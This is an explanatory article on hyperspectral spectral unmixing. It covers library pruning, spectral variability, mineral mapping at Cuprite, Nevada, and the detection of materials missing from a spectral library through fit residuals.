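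Their method first *prunes* the library by discarding spectra that probably don't occur in the image. The standard pruning technique is MUSIC. Without noise, every pixel is a weighted sum of the spectra in the scene, so the pixels of an image with eight materials lie in an eight-dimensional subspace, which a computer can estimate from the pixels alone. MUSIC scores each library spectrum by how much of it lies outside this subspace. If the library is exact, the spectra of the materials in the image score zero.

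An error in a library spectrum pushes it out of the span, so MUSIC may discard a material that is present. The mismatch-tolerant version, RMUSIC, moves each spectrum a limited distance towards the span, then measures how much of it remains outside. In the study's main setting, this distance is about 8% of the length of the shortest library spectrum, enough to turn a spectrum by less than 5 degrees.

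Fu and colleagues compared ordinary MUSIC with RMUSIC in 1,000 trials at each setting. Each trial used eight randomly chosen materials, and each method cut the library from 332 spectra to 40. A trial succeeded only if the reduced library contained all eight true materials. MUSIC often lost some, even when the mismatch was small, and RMUSIC kept all eight much more often at every level of mismatch. Unless the mismatch was very large, RMUSIC did better keeping 20 spectra than MUSIC did keeping 60.

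When the library was fairly accurate, letting RMUSIC tolerate larger deviations from the library spectra made it slightly worse, because similar spectra became harder to tell apart. Unmixing was also much less accurate with a pruned library of 60 spectra than with one of 20, even though the larger library is more likely to contain all the true materials.

Pruning might also help when a material has no library spectrum, although these experiments did not test that. In the earlier example, the image contains soil and moss, but the library has only soil and grass. If the image has many pixels with different shares of soil and moss, those pixels span the plane through the soil and moss spectra. Grass lies 37 degrees from that plane, or 32 degrees after RMUSIC has adjusted its spectrum as far as it can. Soil lies in the plane, so a suitable cut-off would keep soil and remove grass, leaving the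 moss unexplained. But this works only if the false candidate lies well outside the span. Spectral libraries can contain spectra just 3 degrees apart, so pruning could easily keep a material whose spectrum is close to that of the missing one.

After pruning, the unmixing method DANSER adjusts the remaining atoms while it estimates the weights. Let Y be the image, with one column per pixel, and let cᵏ be the list of atom k's weights across all pixels. DANSER looks for adjusted atoms d′ₖ, which form a matrix D′, and weights C that

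minimise ½‖Y − D′C‖² + λ(‖c¹‖ᵖ + … + ‖cᴷ‖ᵖ), with ‖d′ₖ − dₖ‖ ≤ ε and no negative weights.

Here K is the number of atoms left after pruning, p is a number between 0 and 1 (the simulations use ½), and ε is the furthest an atom may move. Once an atom is in use, the penalty for adding more of it grows slowly, so the method prefers to reuse a few atoms throughout the image. It solves the problem in small steps:

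1. It starts from the weights found by an ordinary method that leaves the library unchanged.
2. It holds the atoms fixed and updates each atom's weights in turn, replacing any negative weight with zero.
3. It holds the weights fixed and shifts the atoms so that they fit the image better.
4. If an atom has moved further than ε from its library spectrum, the method pulls an auxiliary copy back to that limit. A strong penalty then keeps the atom used in the fit close to this copy.
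5. It increases the penalty on atoms whose weights are small across the image, which drives them towards zero, and returns to step 2 until the weights stop changing.

The procedure settles on a solution that no small change can improve, though it may not be the best one overall. In the simulations, DANSER estimated abundances more accurately than *collaborative sparse regression* (CSR), a method that also favours using few atoms across the image but cannot adjust them. DANSER was slower, taking about 16 seconds at the largest mismatch compared with less than one for CSR.

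Fu and colleagues also tried the method on an AVIRIS image of Cuprite, a Nevada site whose main minerals geologists have mapped. RMUSIC's scores for the 332 library spectra fell into two groups. The researchers set a cutoff between the groups by eye and kept 79 spectra, including those of the four prominent minerals they were looking for. DANSER then used 15 of the 79, and CSR used 19. A separate algorithm estimated that the scene contains 16 materials.

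The close match between the counts of 15 and 16 materials is limited evidence that the right ones were selected, because a method can find the right number of materials and still name some of them wrongly. Only four abundance maps were compared with the reference map, and only by eye. DANSER also assumes that the library has a spectrum for every material present, and nobody knows whether the 332 spectra used at Cuprite met that condition.

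### Several spectra for each material

A method can also choose among several measured spectra of a material instead of adjusting one. Multiple endmember spectral mixture analysis (MESMA) gives each material a set of spectra, such as soil at different levels of moisture. For each pixel, it tries every combination of one spectrum from each set, finds the shares that fit best, and keeps the combination with the smallest error. Dennison and Roberts (2003) describe a more flexible form in which the number and type of materials can also differ from pixel to pixel. According to *Unmixing urban hyperspectral imagery with a Gaussian mixture model on endmember variability* (2018), thresholds limit how complicated the description of a pixel may become.

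Because the number of combinations grows quickly, Dennison and Roberts looked for a small set of representative spectra. They used each library spectrum to model the others in its class and preferred the one with the smallest average error. A smaller set makes the search faster, but a spectrum that represents its class well on average may be a poor match for an unusual patch of ground.

Borsoi, Imbiriba and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Generative Models for Library Augmentation in Multiple Endmember Spectral Mixture Analysis*, measured how well MESMA performs when the library fits the scene badly. They took spectra of soil, vegetation and water from a real image and split them into two groups. They multiplied each spectrum in one group by a random factor between 0.75 and 1.25, added a random offset between −0.15 and 0.15, and used the results to simulate pixels. The other group supplied the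 library, with only five spectra per material. The library therefore contained all three materials, but its spectra did not exactly match those in the simulated pixels.

The study then added artificial spectra to the library. For each material, a small neural network learned to compress a spectrum into two numbers and rebuild it. Feeding random pairs of numbers into the second half of the network produces new spectra that resemble the originals. Adding three of these per material reduced the typical error in the abundances by 16%, from 0.0182 to 0.0153 on a scale where 1 is a whole pixel, averaged over 10,000 repetitions. It also required more computation, because MESMA had to try 512 combinations per pixel instead of 125. Further artificial spectra helped only slightly, with an error of 0.0150 at six per material.

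The same experiment also tested GLMM, a method that estimates the materials' spectra from the image itself. Its reconstruction error was 27% lower than that of MESMA with the original library, but its abundance error was two and a half times as large. Borsoi and colleagues warn that reconstruction error is a poor measure of unmixing quality, because many combinations of spectra and abundances can reproduce the same image.

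In a test on part of the Cuprite image, the researchers instead used a physical model of how minerals scatter light to add variants to the library. The maps of alunite and muscovite improved, but all the kaolinite appeared in the muscovite map. Because the library contained both minerals, this was confusion between library entries, which the extra variants did not prevent.

Variation in a material's spectrum has a milder effect than a material missing from the library, if the variation averages out. Bryan, Hoff and Reeves (2026), in *Efficient spectral unmixing using endmember variability*, assume that the library covers every material and that researchers know each material's average spectrum and how it varies. Ordinary least squares with the average spectra then gives estimates that are correct on average, although individual estimates scatter. A consistent shift in the spectra would violate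 the assumption that the averages are known, for example if the soil throughout the scene were damp but the library's average came from dry soil.

Bryan and colleagues also show that the variation contains information about the shares. For example, if trees vary a lot in certain wavelength bands, a large residual in those bands is evidence that the pixel contains many trees. An estimator that uses this information can be more precise than any unbiased linear one. But if an unlisted material left a residual in the same bands, the estimator would presumably count it as more trees, so the extra precision depends on the list of materials being complete.

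### Endmembers built from blends

Unlike MESMA, which chooses among stored spectra, other methods combine them into new ones. In *SUnAA*, Rasti, Zouaoui and colleagues (2023) assume that the spectrum of each material in the scene, called an endmember, is a blend of library spectra. With D as the library, they approximate the image Y by the product DBA. Each column of B gives the proportions of library spectra in one endmember, and each column of A gives the proportions of endmembers in one pixel. In both matrices, the entries are non-negative and each column sums to one. The method alternates between improving A and improving B, and the user must specify the number of endmembers.

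The two simulations in *SUnAA* mixed spectra from the library, and the errors were sometimes large even though the library contained the exact spectrum of every material. In the easier simulation, which mixed five materials, the error in the abundances was 27% of their total size (the square root of the sum of their squares) at the highest noise level and 3% at the lowest. In the harder one, no pixel was pure and two of the six materials had nearly the same featureless spectrum at different brightnesses. The error was 33% at the highest noise level and 26% at the lowest, where a conventional sparse method called S²WSU had an error of about 43%.

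A blend always lies between existing library spectra, so it can't be brighter in any band than the brightest of them or have an absorption feature that none of them has. In the small soil-and-grass library, soil is (1, 0, 0) and grass is (0, 1, 0), so every blend has a zero in the last band and none can match moss, (0, 0.8, 0.6). The damp soil from the previous section, (0.8, 0.6, 0), lies in the same plane as soil and grass, but no blend matches it either. The closest is 60% soil and 40% grass, (0.6, 0.4, 0), which is 28% too dark.

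Blends also make labels less certain. A blend of 60% soil and 40% grass could represent a form of soil or a patch of ground where soil and grass always occur together, and the fit can't distinguish the two. At Cuprite, Rasti and colleagues matched three of their 16 estimated endmembers to chalcedony, alunite and kaolinite. Researchers name the latents of a sparse autoencoder in a similar way after training it.

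*MiSiSUn* addresses the related problem that the blends may not correspond to any real material. When an image has no pure pixels, several sets of endmembers can surround the data and fit it equally well. *MiSiSUn* adds a penalty that pulls the endmembers towards the average pixel, which favours a set that encloses the data more tightly. In simulations with six materials, this improved accuracy by 1 to just over 3 decibels compared with similar methods, making abundance errors roughly 10 to 30% smaller. The penalty helps choose among possible blends, but it cannot produce a spectrum outside the range of the library.

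At Cuprite, an algorithm called FaSUn, which uses the same blending model as SUnAA, estimated an alunite spectrum only 1.5 degrees from the chosen library spectrum, while SUnAA's was 7.7 degrees away. Yet SUnAA's map of alunite agreed better with the reference map, possibly because the library spectrum did not match the mineral in the scene. None of the blending methods reproduced the shape of sphene's almost featureless spectrum, although MiSiSUn came within 3.5 degrees of sphene's library spectrum, a cosine similarity of 0.998. Two spectra can therefore have a high cosine similarity and still differ in the details that identify a material.

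The assumed number of endmembers may also cause errors. For the same area of Cuprite, the SUnAA experiment assumed 16 and the MiSiSUn experiment assumed 12. If 16 is right, a model with 12 must omit some materials or merge them with others, even if the library contains them all.

### Withholding a component

The experiments differ in what the library contained, and so in which failure they can measure:

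| Experiment | Were all the components in the library? | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Okin and Roberts, clean library | Yes, exactly | Confusion caused by noise |
| Okin and Roberts, noisy library | Yes, with small errors | Confusion with slight variation |
| Fu and colleagues, simulations | Yes, with random errors | Variation |
| Borsoi and colleagues, simulation | Yes, in different forms | Variation |
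| SUnAA and MiSiSUn, simulations | Yes, from the same library | Confusion in heavily mixed pixels |
| Cell-type benchmark, described below | No, one removed at a time | Absence |

The last row comes from genetics, where researchers face almost the same problem. The gene activity of a tissue sample is roughly the sum of the activity of its cell types, weighted by how common each one is. *Deconvolution* estimates these proportions using a reference list of typical cells, often by least squares with non-negative weights, as in unmixing.

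*Benchmarking of cell type deconvolution pipelines for transcriptomics data* describes a test of what happens when the reference lacks a cell type that is in the mixture. The researchers made artificial mixtures of 100 blood cells each, so they knew the true proportions. They ran four leading methods with a complete reference, then removed one cell type at a time from the reference and compared the errors. The mixtures stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the missing cell type.

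Other work on cells also suggests that the damage depends on how closely the missing types resemble those in the reference. Ivich, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Missing cell types in single-cell references impact deconvolution of bulk data*, found that missing types affect the results but can be detected. *Integration of Bulk and Single-Cell RNA Sequencing Analyses in Biomedicine* warns of systematic bias, particularly when the missing cells resemble ones in the reference. *Discovering reference-missing cell types in bulk transcriptomics* used simulations to show that this similarity and the proportion of missing cells both affect how well a method can recover them. The same pattern follows from the algebra of false weight, although cells and minerals differ in many ways, and concepts may differ from both even more.

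Methods that force the shares to sum to one overstate the total share of the listed materials by exactly the share of the missing material. If a missing material covers 20% of a pixel, the listed materials cover 80%, but the method must report 100%, which is 20 percentage points too much. If two materials are listed, their root-mean-square error is at least 10 points, and it is larger if one of them absorbs most of the excess. By comparison, MESMA's typical error was less than 2 points in the simulation by Borsoi and colleagues, where every material was in the library.

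Without the sum-to-one rule, the total excess depends on the missing material's spectrum. It was smaller than the missing share in one of the two earlier moss examples and larger in the other.

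## Mineral mapping at Cuprite with large spectral libraries

Tests on real ground, unlike simulations, need a place that geologists have already studied closely. Many researchers use Cuprite, a mining district about 200 km northwest of Las Vegas where hot, acidic water altered the rocks millions of years ago. Kruse (2002) describes a relatively undisturbed site with well-exposed minerals, mainly kaolinite (a clay), alunite (a sulfate) and silica. According to USGS's *Mineral map derived from AVIRIS data obtained over Cuprite, Nevada*, the desert surface also changes little from year to year, so researchers can compare sensors and algorithms across flights and check the results on foot. Researchers still use the site for new instruments. For example, Bedini (2023) mapped its minerals using data from the EnMAP satellite.

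### The reference map and its gaps

Most unmixing studies compare their results with a mineral map that the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) made from AVIRIS data collected in 1995. Clark, Swayze and colleagues (2003), in *Imaging spectroscopy*, describe Tetracorder, the software used to make the map. Tetracorder compares the shape of each absorption feature in a pixel with the same feature in the library spectra, rather than fitting weighted sums, and then applies rules that geologists wrote. For example, it rejects montmorillonite if the pixel also has a clear absorption near 2.35 micrometres, which montmorillonite lacks. Within each group of wavelengths, it picks the single best match, or returns "no answer" if nothing matches well enough.

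The rules were necessary because, for many materials, any fit threshold strict enough to exclude false identifications also excluded real ones. When Clark and colleagues matched the Cuprite image to kaolinite alone, they got a kaolinite-like response over large areas where they knew there was no kaolinite.

They checked the finished method by collecting rocks at seven points across a hill and identifying the minerals with X-ray diffraction. The map's identifications were correct but incomplete. Every sample contained quartz, at least 20% by weight in six of the eight, but Tetracorder listed no quartz at any of the seven points. Ordinary quartz has no absorption feature at these wavelengths. At the last point, the map correctly showed alunite, but the rock contained only 5 to 20% alunite and more quartz than that.

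A single label also covers a range of mixtures. In simulated blends of kaolinite and montmorillonite, Tetracorder labeled the blends as kaolinite until montmorillonite reached about 27%, even though its library included a 50:50 blend. So if an unmixing method reports 20% montmorillonite in a pixel that the map labels kaolinite, we can't tell from the map whether the method is wrong.

The image and the map also differ in date. Most studies unmix a publicly available image from 1997, and Iordache, Bioucas-Dias and Plaza (2014), in *Collaborative Sparse Regression for Hyperspectral Unmixing*, conclude that it can't be compared directly with the 1995 map, which they use only as a qualitative guide. The minerals are unlikely to have moved in two years, but maps of unchanged ground can still differ. For a master's thesis, *Evaluating Reproducibility and Accuracy of Hyperspectral Mineral Maps Using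 Multi-Temporal AVIRIS Images*, Jiang (2019) mapped Cuprite from images taken in 2006, 2008 and 2010. The maps agreed on only about 60% of identifications when the mineral spectra were taken from each image separately, and on about 85% when all three maps used the same set. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the choice of spectra.

Researchers have not agreed on how many minerals to look for. *Hyperspectral Unmixing* (2017) lists published versions of the ground truth with 10, 12 and 14 minerals. *Hyperspectral Unmixing via Turbo Bilinear Approximate Message Passing* (2015) assumed five, and warns that it is unclear which materials are really in the scene. *Spectral Unmixing of Hyperspectral Imagery using Multilayer NMF* (2014) began with 14, kept one of each very similar pair and added chalcedony, a form of silica, to reach 12. Because that list includes only one of each pair,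 it can't be used to test whether a method confuses the two. *MiSiSUn* had several library spectra for each mineral and used as references the ones whose abundance maps looked most like the geological map, so some of the agreement between library and map results from this selection.

### Fits with 481 minerals

Preston and Basener (2024), in *Theoretical and Practical Progress in Hyperspectral Pixel Unmixing with Large Spectral Libraries*, tested how well common regression methods identify a known mineral from a large library. They used 481 mineral spectra from the USGS and 50 wavelength bands between 2 and 2.5 micrometres. They chose one area of the Cuprite image that was mostly alunite and one that was mostly kaolinite, and counted the expected mineral as detected if its weight was at least 0.1.

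Besides ordinary and non-negative least squares, they tried *lasso*, which uses the same penalty as sparse coding, and *ridge*, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. Forward stepwise regression adds one spectrum at a time, and backward stepwise regression starts with all the spectra and removes one at a time.

| Method | Alunite area: minerals used | Error | Detected? | Kaolinite area: minerals used | Error | Detected? |
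|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 481 | 0.02 | Yes | 481 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Non-negative least squares | 9 | 0.03 | Yes | 9 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Ridge | 143 | 0.05 | No | 172 | 0.04 | No |
| Lasso | 3 | 0.03 | Yes | 4 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Forward stepwise | 2 | 0.03 | Yes | 2 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Backward stepwise | 3 | 0.05 | Yes | 3 | 0.05 | Yes |

Ordinary least squares had the lowest error in both areas, but it used all 481 minerals and gave some of them negative amounts, which is physically impossible. A close fit is expected here because the library has far more spectra than bands. In the alunite area, one other method had the same error of 0.02 but used only two minerals instead of 481. It averaged many small models that also allowed products of two spectra.

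The error figures also describe only the best case in each area and give little information about a typical pixel. Preston and Basener built one average model for each area, compared its spectrum with the fitted spectra of the individual pixels, and reported the smallest difference.

The detection test is also lenient because it requires only that the expected mineral be on the list, so ordinary least squares passes despite listing hundreds of other minerals. Ridge fails because its penalty favours many small weights over a few large ones, and no expected mineral reached a weight of 0.1. Preston and Basener recommend lasso, which found both minerals, produced short lists and took about two seconds or less.

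### When a near relative is good enough

Their follow-up looked at the other minerals on the lists. Preston and Basener (2025), in *Hyperspectral Unmixing Using Iterative, Sparse and Ensambling Approaches for Large Spectral Libraries*, used the same library and the same two kinds of area, and compared the chemistry of the selected minerals with that of the expected one. In the kaolinite area, lasso most often chose these:

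| Mineral | Chemical makeup | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| Kaolinite (two library spectra) | Aluminium silicate with hydroxide | 0.70 |
| Dickite | Same formula as kaolinite | 0.22 |
| Gibbsite | Aluminium hydroxide | 0.12 |
| Mascagnite | Ammonium sulfate | 0.12 |
| Elbaite | Silicate with sodium, lithium, aluminium and boron | 0.10 |
| Epidote | Silicate with calcium, aluminium and iron | 0.09 |

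Kaolinite and dickite together account for about two thirds of the total weight. The rest went to minerals with a different chemistry. Preston and Basener attribute this to those minerals' resemblance to kaolinite in particular wavelength bands. In the alunite area, the most common minerals alongside alunite were ammonioalunite (a close relative), mascagnite (another sulfate) and hypersthene (a silicate with no chemical connection to alunite).

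The follow-up also measured average errors across pixels, and a lower error often came with fewer detections. In the kaolinite area, lasso included the expected mineral in 97% of pixels with an average error of 0.135. Averaging many small lasso models cut the error to 0.048, but detection fell to 68%. Lasso probably detected the mineral more often partly because it listed about seven spectra per pixel, while the averaged models listed fewer than three. The shrinkage from lasso's penalty also raises its error without changing which spectra it lists. But higher error did not always come with more detections, since the models with products of spectra had both the largest errors and the lowest detection rates in that area.

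Preston and Basener ask whether a model is wrong if it identifies a mineral as a chemically similar lookalike, and answer that it depends on the purpose. Their example is ancylite, a group of strontium carbonates that contain varying rare-earth elements. Confusing the lanthanum variety with the cerium one doesn't matter to someone looking for any ancylite, but it presumably would to a mining company that wanted only cerium.

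Dickite has the same formula as kaolinite but a different crystal structure. The two are interchangeable for a general map of clays, but a geologist reconstructing Cuprite's history needs to tell them apart. According to *Mapping advanced argillic alteration at Cuprite, Nevada, using imaging spectroscopy* (2014), dickite with sodium-rich alunite may mark channels where hot water once rose, while an intimate mixture of sodium and potassium alunite marks cooler areas. Reporting kaolinite in place of dickite, or one alunite in place of another, would lose that evidence.

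So a substitute mineral is not acceptable just because it has the same formula as the true one. A better test is whether the person using the list would make the same decision if it named the true mineral instead.

Chemical similarity also doesn't reliably predict which substitutions will happen, because the fit depends only on the spectra. For instance, opal partly covered with lichen has a spectrum like that of chalcedony. If concept dictionaries behave the same way, the atom with the most similar vector will stand in for a missing concept, whether or not its meaning is similar.

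Variants of the same mineral cause a simpler problem. *Elastic net*, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, divided the kaolinite among five library spectra. None received more than 0.11, but together they received 0.42. Applying a threshold to each spectrum separately could miss a mineral that dominates the pixel, so it makes sense to add up the variants first.

### Making pixels share their minerals

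Preston and Basener's methods treat each pixel separately, although neighbouring pixels usually contain many of the same minerals. Collaborative sparse regression, which Iordache and colleagues developed for unmixing and Fu and colleagues compared with DANSER, makes it cheaper to reuse a spectrum than to introduce a new one. In the notation used for DANSER, but with the library D left unchanged, it chooses the weights C that

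minimise ‖Y − DC‖² + λ(‖c¹‖ + … + ‖cᵐ‖), with no negative weights,

where m is the number of spectra in the library and ‖cᵏ‖ is the length of the list, treated as a vector. Suppose 100 pixels each need a weight of 0.1 on some spectrum. If they all use the same one, its list has length 1 and the penalty is λ. If each uses a different one, the penalty is 10λ. An ordinary sparsity penalty would be 10λ in both cases.

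Iordache and colleagues tested the method with 240 spectra of 55 minerals, with 1 to 17 variants of each mineral. In simulated images made from two, four or six of these spectra, it was more accurate than the methods that treat pixels separately, and it used fewer spectra. All the methods scored better when the researchers added up the weights of each mineral's variants, because the methods had often selected the wrong variant of the right mineral.

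At Cuprite, the method gave weights above 0.05 to an average of 5.53 spectra per pixel, which belonged to an average of 5.07 minerals, so it rarely used two variants of one mineral in the same pixel. Iordache and colleagues visually compared its maps of alunite, buddingtonite, chalcedony and montmorillonite with the USGS map. In the areas that the USGS map assigns to each mineral, the weights were generally at least as high as those from the separate fits. This is encouraging for these four minerals, but the comparison did not cover the others that the method selected.

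Sharing should remove scattered mistakes that noise causes in individual pixels. It may not help with a mineral that has no library spectrum, and could even make the error more stable. Under the shared penalty, an unused spectrum enters when the vector of its positive overlaps with the residuals has a Euclidean length above λ/2. An overlap of 0.01 in each of 10,000 pixels gives a length of 1, the same as an overlap of 1 in a single pixel. If a missing mineral is widespread, a lookalike could enter easily because it would overlap slightly with the residual almost everywhere. A real mineral confined to a few pixels would have much less support. These are inferences from the formula, since the simulations used a complete library.

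### Evidence without a full inventory

The negative amounts in the 481-mineral fit show, without any knowledge of what is on the ground, that a fit can have a low error and still give a false list of minerals. Field samples can confirm that a particular mineral is present at a given spot.

The rate of spurious selection is much harder to measure, because doing so requires a complete list of what each pixel contains. For example, the weight of 0.12 on gibbsite in the kaolinite area could mean that gibbsite is present, that it is standing in for a mineral with no library spectrum, or that it is correcting for kaolinite that looks slightly different from the library's version. Clark and colleagues report X-ray results for more than two dozen Cuprite samples, and none lists gibbsite, mascagnite, elbaite or epidote. That makes the first explanation less likely, but the samples can cover only a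 small fraction of the 140,000 pixels in the image that Preston and Basener used. X-ray diffraction can also miss small amounts of iron minerals that visibly colour a rock, and when geologists grind up a whole sample, it measures the interior as well as the surface that reflected the light.

The choice of test pixels can also make the results look better. A second study, Preston and Basener's *Spectral Umixing Comparison with Sparse, Iterative and Mixed Integer Programming Models* (2025), selected pixels with a detector that scored how strongly each one matched a library spectrum of the target mineral. This favours pixels that the library already fits well and leaves out those where the mineral is present in an unfamiliar form. Even so, the methods often ranked the right mineral far down the list. Lasso included montmorillonite in 85% of the pixels chosen for it, but it scored only 0.14 on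 a scale from 0 to 1 for ranking the target near the top, and no method scored above 0.18.

Researchers could study substitution at Cuprite without a full inventory of the minerals in each pixel by fitting the kaolinite area with the complete library, deleting every kaolinite spectrum and fitting it again. Any spectrum that gained weight in the second fit would be substituting for kaolinite. None of these studies did this. Preston and Basener come closest, observing that when a fit left out the target, a mineral from the same chemical category commonly took its place. But the target was still in the library, so those fits confused available spectra, and a library without the target might produce different substitutes.

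## Finding a missing material from the residual

In an ordinary survey, nobody knows which material the library lacks, so researchers look for traces of it in the residual. The search usually goes like this:

1. Fit each pixel with the listed materials.
2. Subtract the fitted spectrum from the measured one.
3. Compare the size of the remainder with the noise expected from the sensor.
4. Look for structure in the remainder, such as a dip at particular wavelengths or a patch of neighbouring pixels with similar remainders.
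5. Propose a spectrum for the missing material, add it to the library and fit again.

The third step often relies on one number per pixel, the root-mean-square error over all bands, which can miss a narrow feature. Suppose a sensor has 200 bands with random noise of 0.005 in each, and an unlisted mineral darkens one band by 0.02. That dip is four times the noise in its band, but the root-mean-square error rises by only 4%, from 0.0050 to 0.0052. Noise alone makes this error vary by about 5% from pixel to pixel.

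Checking every band separately would find the dip but would also produce false alarms. In an invented example with an image of 40,000 pixels, noise alone would cause a dip that deep in about 250 pixels. If the rule also required a neighbouring pixel to have a dip in the same band, noise would satisfy it in only about one image in 60. These figures assume that the noise is independent between bands and pixels, which may not hold if detector faults leave stripes across the image.

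The fifth step is harder than it looks, because the residual contains only the part of the missing material's spectrum that the known materials couldn't fit. The moss in the earlier example left a residual of (0, 0, 0.24) because the fit attributed the rest of its spectrum to grass. In a library containing sand, (0, 0, 1), that residual would match sand perfectly. Researchers therefore often take the new spectrum from a badly fitted pixel instead of from the residual.

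Mustard (1991), in *Relationships of Soil, Grass, and Bedrock over the Kaweah Serpentinite Melange*, used the residual to decide how many endmembers an AVIRIS image needed. The image showed foothills of the Sierra Nevada near Fresno, California. Mustard accepted a fit only if it met four conditions:

- The shares were mostly between 0 and 1.
- The average error was close to the sensor noise.
- A map of the error showed little spatial structure.
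- The maps of the materials were coherent and agreed with field observations.

Six endmembers met the conditions: green vegetation, dry grass, three soils and "shade", an almost black spectrum that accounts for shadows and dark slopes. The error was too large or had visible structure with fewer endmembers, and adding more produced impossible shares or maps that made no sense.

A few patches of high error remained, mostly on irrigated lawns and along streams. The library had a vegetation spectrum, but it came from an orchard, and the lawns and streamside plants had different spectra. A search for missing materials would have raised a false alarm there.

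### Narrow features and broad ones

Sabol, Adams and Smith (1992), in *Quantitative Subpixel Spectral Detection of Targets in Multispectral Images*, compared two ways of detecting a material that fills only part of a pixel. In the first, the target has its own endmember and the fit estimates its share. In the second, the target has to show up in the residual. They simulated realistic backgrounds, instruments and terrain to work out how much of the target had to be present for each method to detect it. The residual method did better when the target's distinctive spectral feature was narrow.

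Leaving the target out of the fit can help, probably because errors in the background spectra tend to vary smoothly with wavelength. These errors can distort the target's fitted share, but an analyst can still see a sharp dip in the residual by comparing a band with its neighbours. If the background spectra were exact and the noise purely random, fitting with or without the target would work about equally well for a feature one band wide, because the fitted share would depend on that same band.

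Many materials have no sharp dip in their spectra. *Discrimination of poorly exposed lithologies in AVIRIS data* points out that a target often differs from its surroundings only in the overall slope and shape of its spectrum, and that detecting it then requires a method that uses the whole spectrum. Combinations of background materials can also reproduce a slope more easily than a sharp dip, so less of the target's spectrum remains in the residual.

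Dry plant matter can resemble soil except for narrow features in its spectrum. *Mapping the Spectral Variability in Photosynthetic and Non-photosynthetic Vegetation, Soils and Shade* reports that three or four endmembers described over 97% of the variation in an AVIRIS image of Jasper Ridge, a biological preserve in California. Giving dead grass, litter and wood an endmember did not separate them from soil. The distinction appeared in the residual when Roberts, Smith and colleagues fitted only green vegetation, soil and shade. At particular wavelengths, dry plants left residuals that the team attributed to the plant compounds lignin and cellulose.

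The team could interpret the residual because chemists already knew where lignin and cellulose absorb light. An unfamiliar material could leave an equally clear residual that nobody could identify. Finding the plants in the residual also would not correct the original fit, which would still assign much of their light to soil. To correct the shares of plants and soil, researchers would need to add a suitable plant spectrum and fit the pixels again.

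### Grouping pixels by what is left over

Capella Zanotta, Haertel and colleagues (2014), in *Linear Spectral Mixing Model for Identifying Potential Missing Endmembers*, tested the whole procedure on satellite images. They fitted each image with vegetation, bare soil and a combined endmember for shade and water. They treated two other components, clouds and water full of suspended sediment, as missing.

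Their method assumes that larger residuals come from missing endmembers. It divides the image into segments according to the residuals and uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to decide which segments probably lack the same endmember. The test compares two sets of values by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. The method then estimates a spectrum for each missing endmember. It found the affected regions and estimated both spectra correctly.

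The result is encouraging because the researchers knew what was missing. But clouds and muddy water are fairly easy targets, since they often cover large areas and an analyst can usually see them without unmixing. The test does not show how well the method would find a rare mineral that resembles a listed one.

One of the sensors, the Landsat Thematic Mapper, has only six non-thermal bands. With so few bands, three free weights can fit about half the squared length of a random spectrum. Clouds and muddy water evidently still left a large enough residual to be detected, but a less distinctive material might not.

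Different materials can leave similar residuals. *Hyperspectral Reconnaissance* describes a test in California's White Mountains, where researchers grouped pixels by their residuals and compared the groups with a geological map. The groups followed the boundaries of three rock units well: a body of granite-like rock, a dolomite, and a shale with thin beds of quartzite. Each unit is fairly uniform across a 15-metre pixel and quite unlike the other two.

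Elsewhere, one group covered parts of two formations, both mixtures of carbonate and other sedimentary rocks. Another formation, which combines shale, quartzite and sandstone, was split among several groups. The loose sediment in the valley had indistinct boundaries because it contained debris from all the surrounding rocks. Counting each group as one missing material would have merged some rock units and divided others.

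### Adding the worst-fitted pixel

Heinz and Chang (2001), in *Fully Constrained Least Squares Linear Spectral Mixture Analysis Method for Material Quantification*, automated the search with an algorithm that can start without any library:

1. It takes the brightest pixel as the first endmember, or starts from spectra that the user already knows.
2. It fits every pixel with the current endmembers, using non-negative shares that sum to one.
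3. It finds the pixel with the largest squared error and adds that pixel's spectrum to the list.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the largest error falls below a threshold.

They first tried it on a volcanic field in Nevada. The largest error levelled off at the fifth round, so they stopped with six endmembers. Five matched materials they had already picked by hand: dry lakebed, shade, cinders, vegetation and rhyolite, a volcanic rock. The sixth was an anomaly they couldn't identify by looking at the image. The estimated shares were worse than with the hand-picked spectra, especially for the lakebed and shade, because a single pixel represents a large and varied area poorly.

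A second test used an aerial image of 64 by 64 pixels, each 1.5 metres wide. It showed a grass field with fifteen panels in five materials and three sizes. Heinz and Chang knew the panels' dimensions, so they could calculate that each material should cover a total of about 6.22 pixels.

They began with the spectra of the five panel materials and four hand-picked background spectra, for trees, grass, road and shade. Over the whole image, every fitting method they tried estimated the amounts of panel material poorly, which they attributed to the four spectra not representing the background well. When they kept the panel spectra but used the algorithm to select the background endmembers, the estimates improved substantially. As the algebra predicts, the missing background components had distorted the estimates for materials whose spectra were in the library, and searching the residuals corrected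 much of the error.

The algorithm also exposed a mistake in the list. Heinz and Chang had averaged two supposedly pure pixels to get the spectrum of the fifth panel material. In the eleventh round, the algorithm added one of those pixels as a new endmember, which suggested that one of the two was a mixture. Heinz and Chang then replaced the average with the spectrum of the pixel that seemed pure.

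When they gave the algorithm no spectra at all, the largest error fell with no clear stopping point. They looked at how quickly it was falling, saw marked drops at rounds 11, 23 and 40, and chose to stop at the last of these, which produced 41 endmembers. These included all five panel materials, but one material appeared twice. Stopping at round 34 or 35 would have avoided the duplicate, but they knew this only because they already knew what the panels were. The algorithm also found something at the edge of the trees that they could not identify.

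The error is a poor guide to when to stop because adding an endmember can never make it larger. A fit can always give the new endmember a weight of zero. So a falling error does not show that the latest addition is a real material, and there are several ways in which it might not be:

The algorithm looks for the pixel with the largest squared error, which will usually have unusually large noise. Even with a complete library, that pixel's error would typically be about 45% above the average in an image of 40,000 pixels and 200 bands with the same level of random noise everywhere. If the threshold were set at the average noise level, the algorithm would add one noisy pixel after another to the library.

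A single damaged pixel can have a larger error than a real material that makes up a small part of each of hundreds of pixels. The algorithm doesn't account for how many pixels share a feature, so it would add the damaged pixel first.

If the listed soil is dry, a patch of damp soil may fit worst. Adding the damp soil improves the fit, but the list then contains the same material twice.

Suppose moss never covers more than 40% of a pixel, with soil covering the rest. The worst-fitted pixel would then be one with 40% moss, (0.60, 0.32, 0.24), and the algorithm would add this blend as though it were a pure material. A pixel with 20% moss would then fit with no residual as half soil and half "new material", so the new material's share would be two and a half times the true share of moss.

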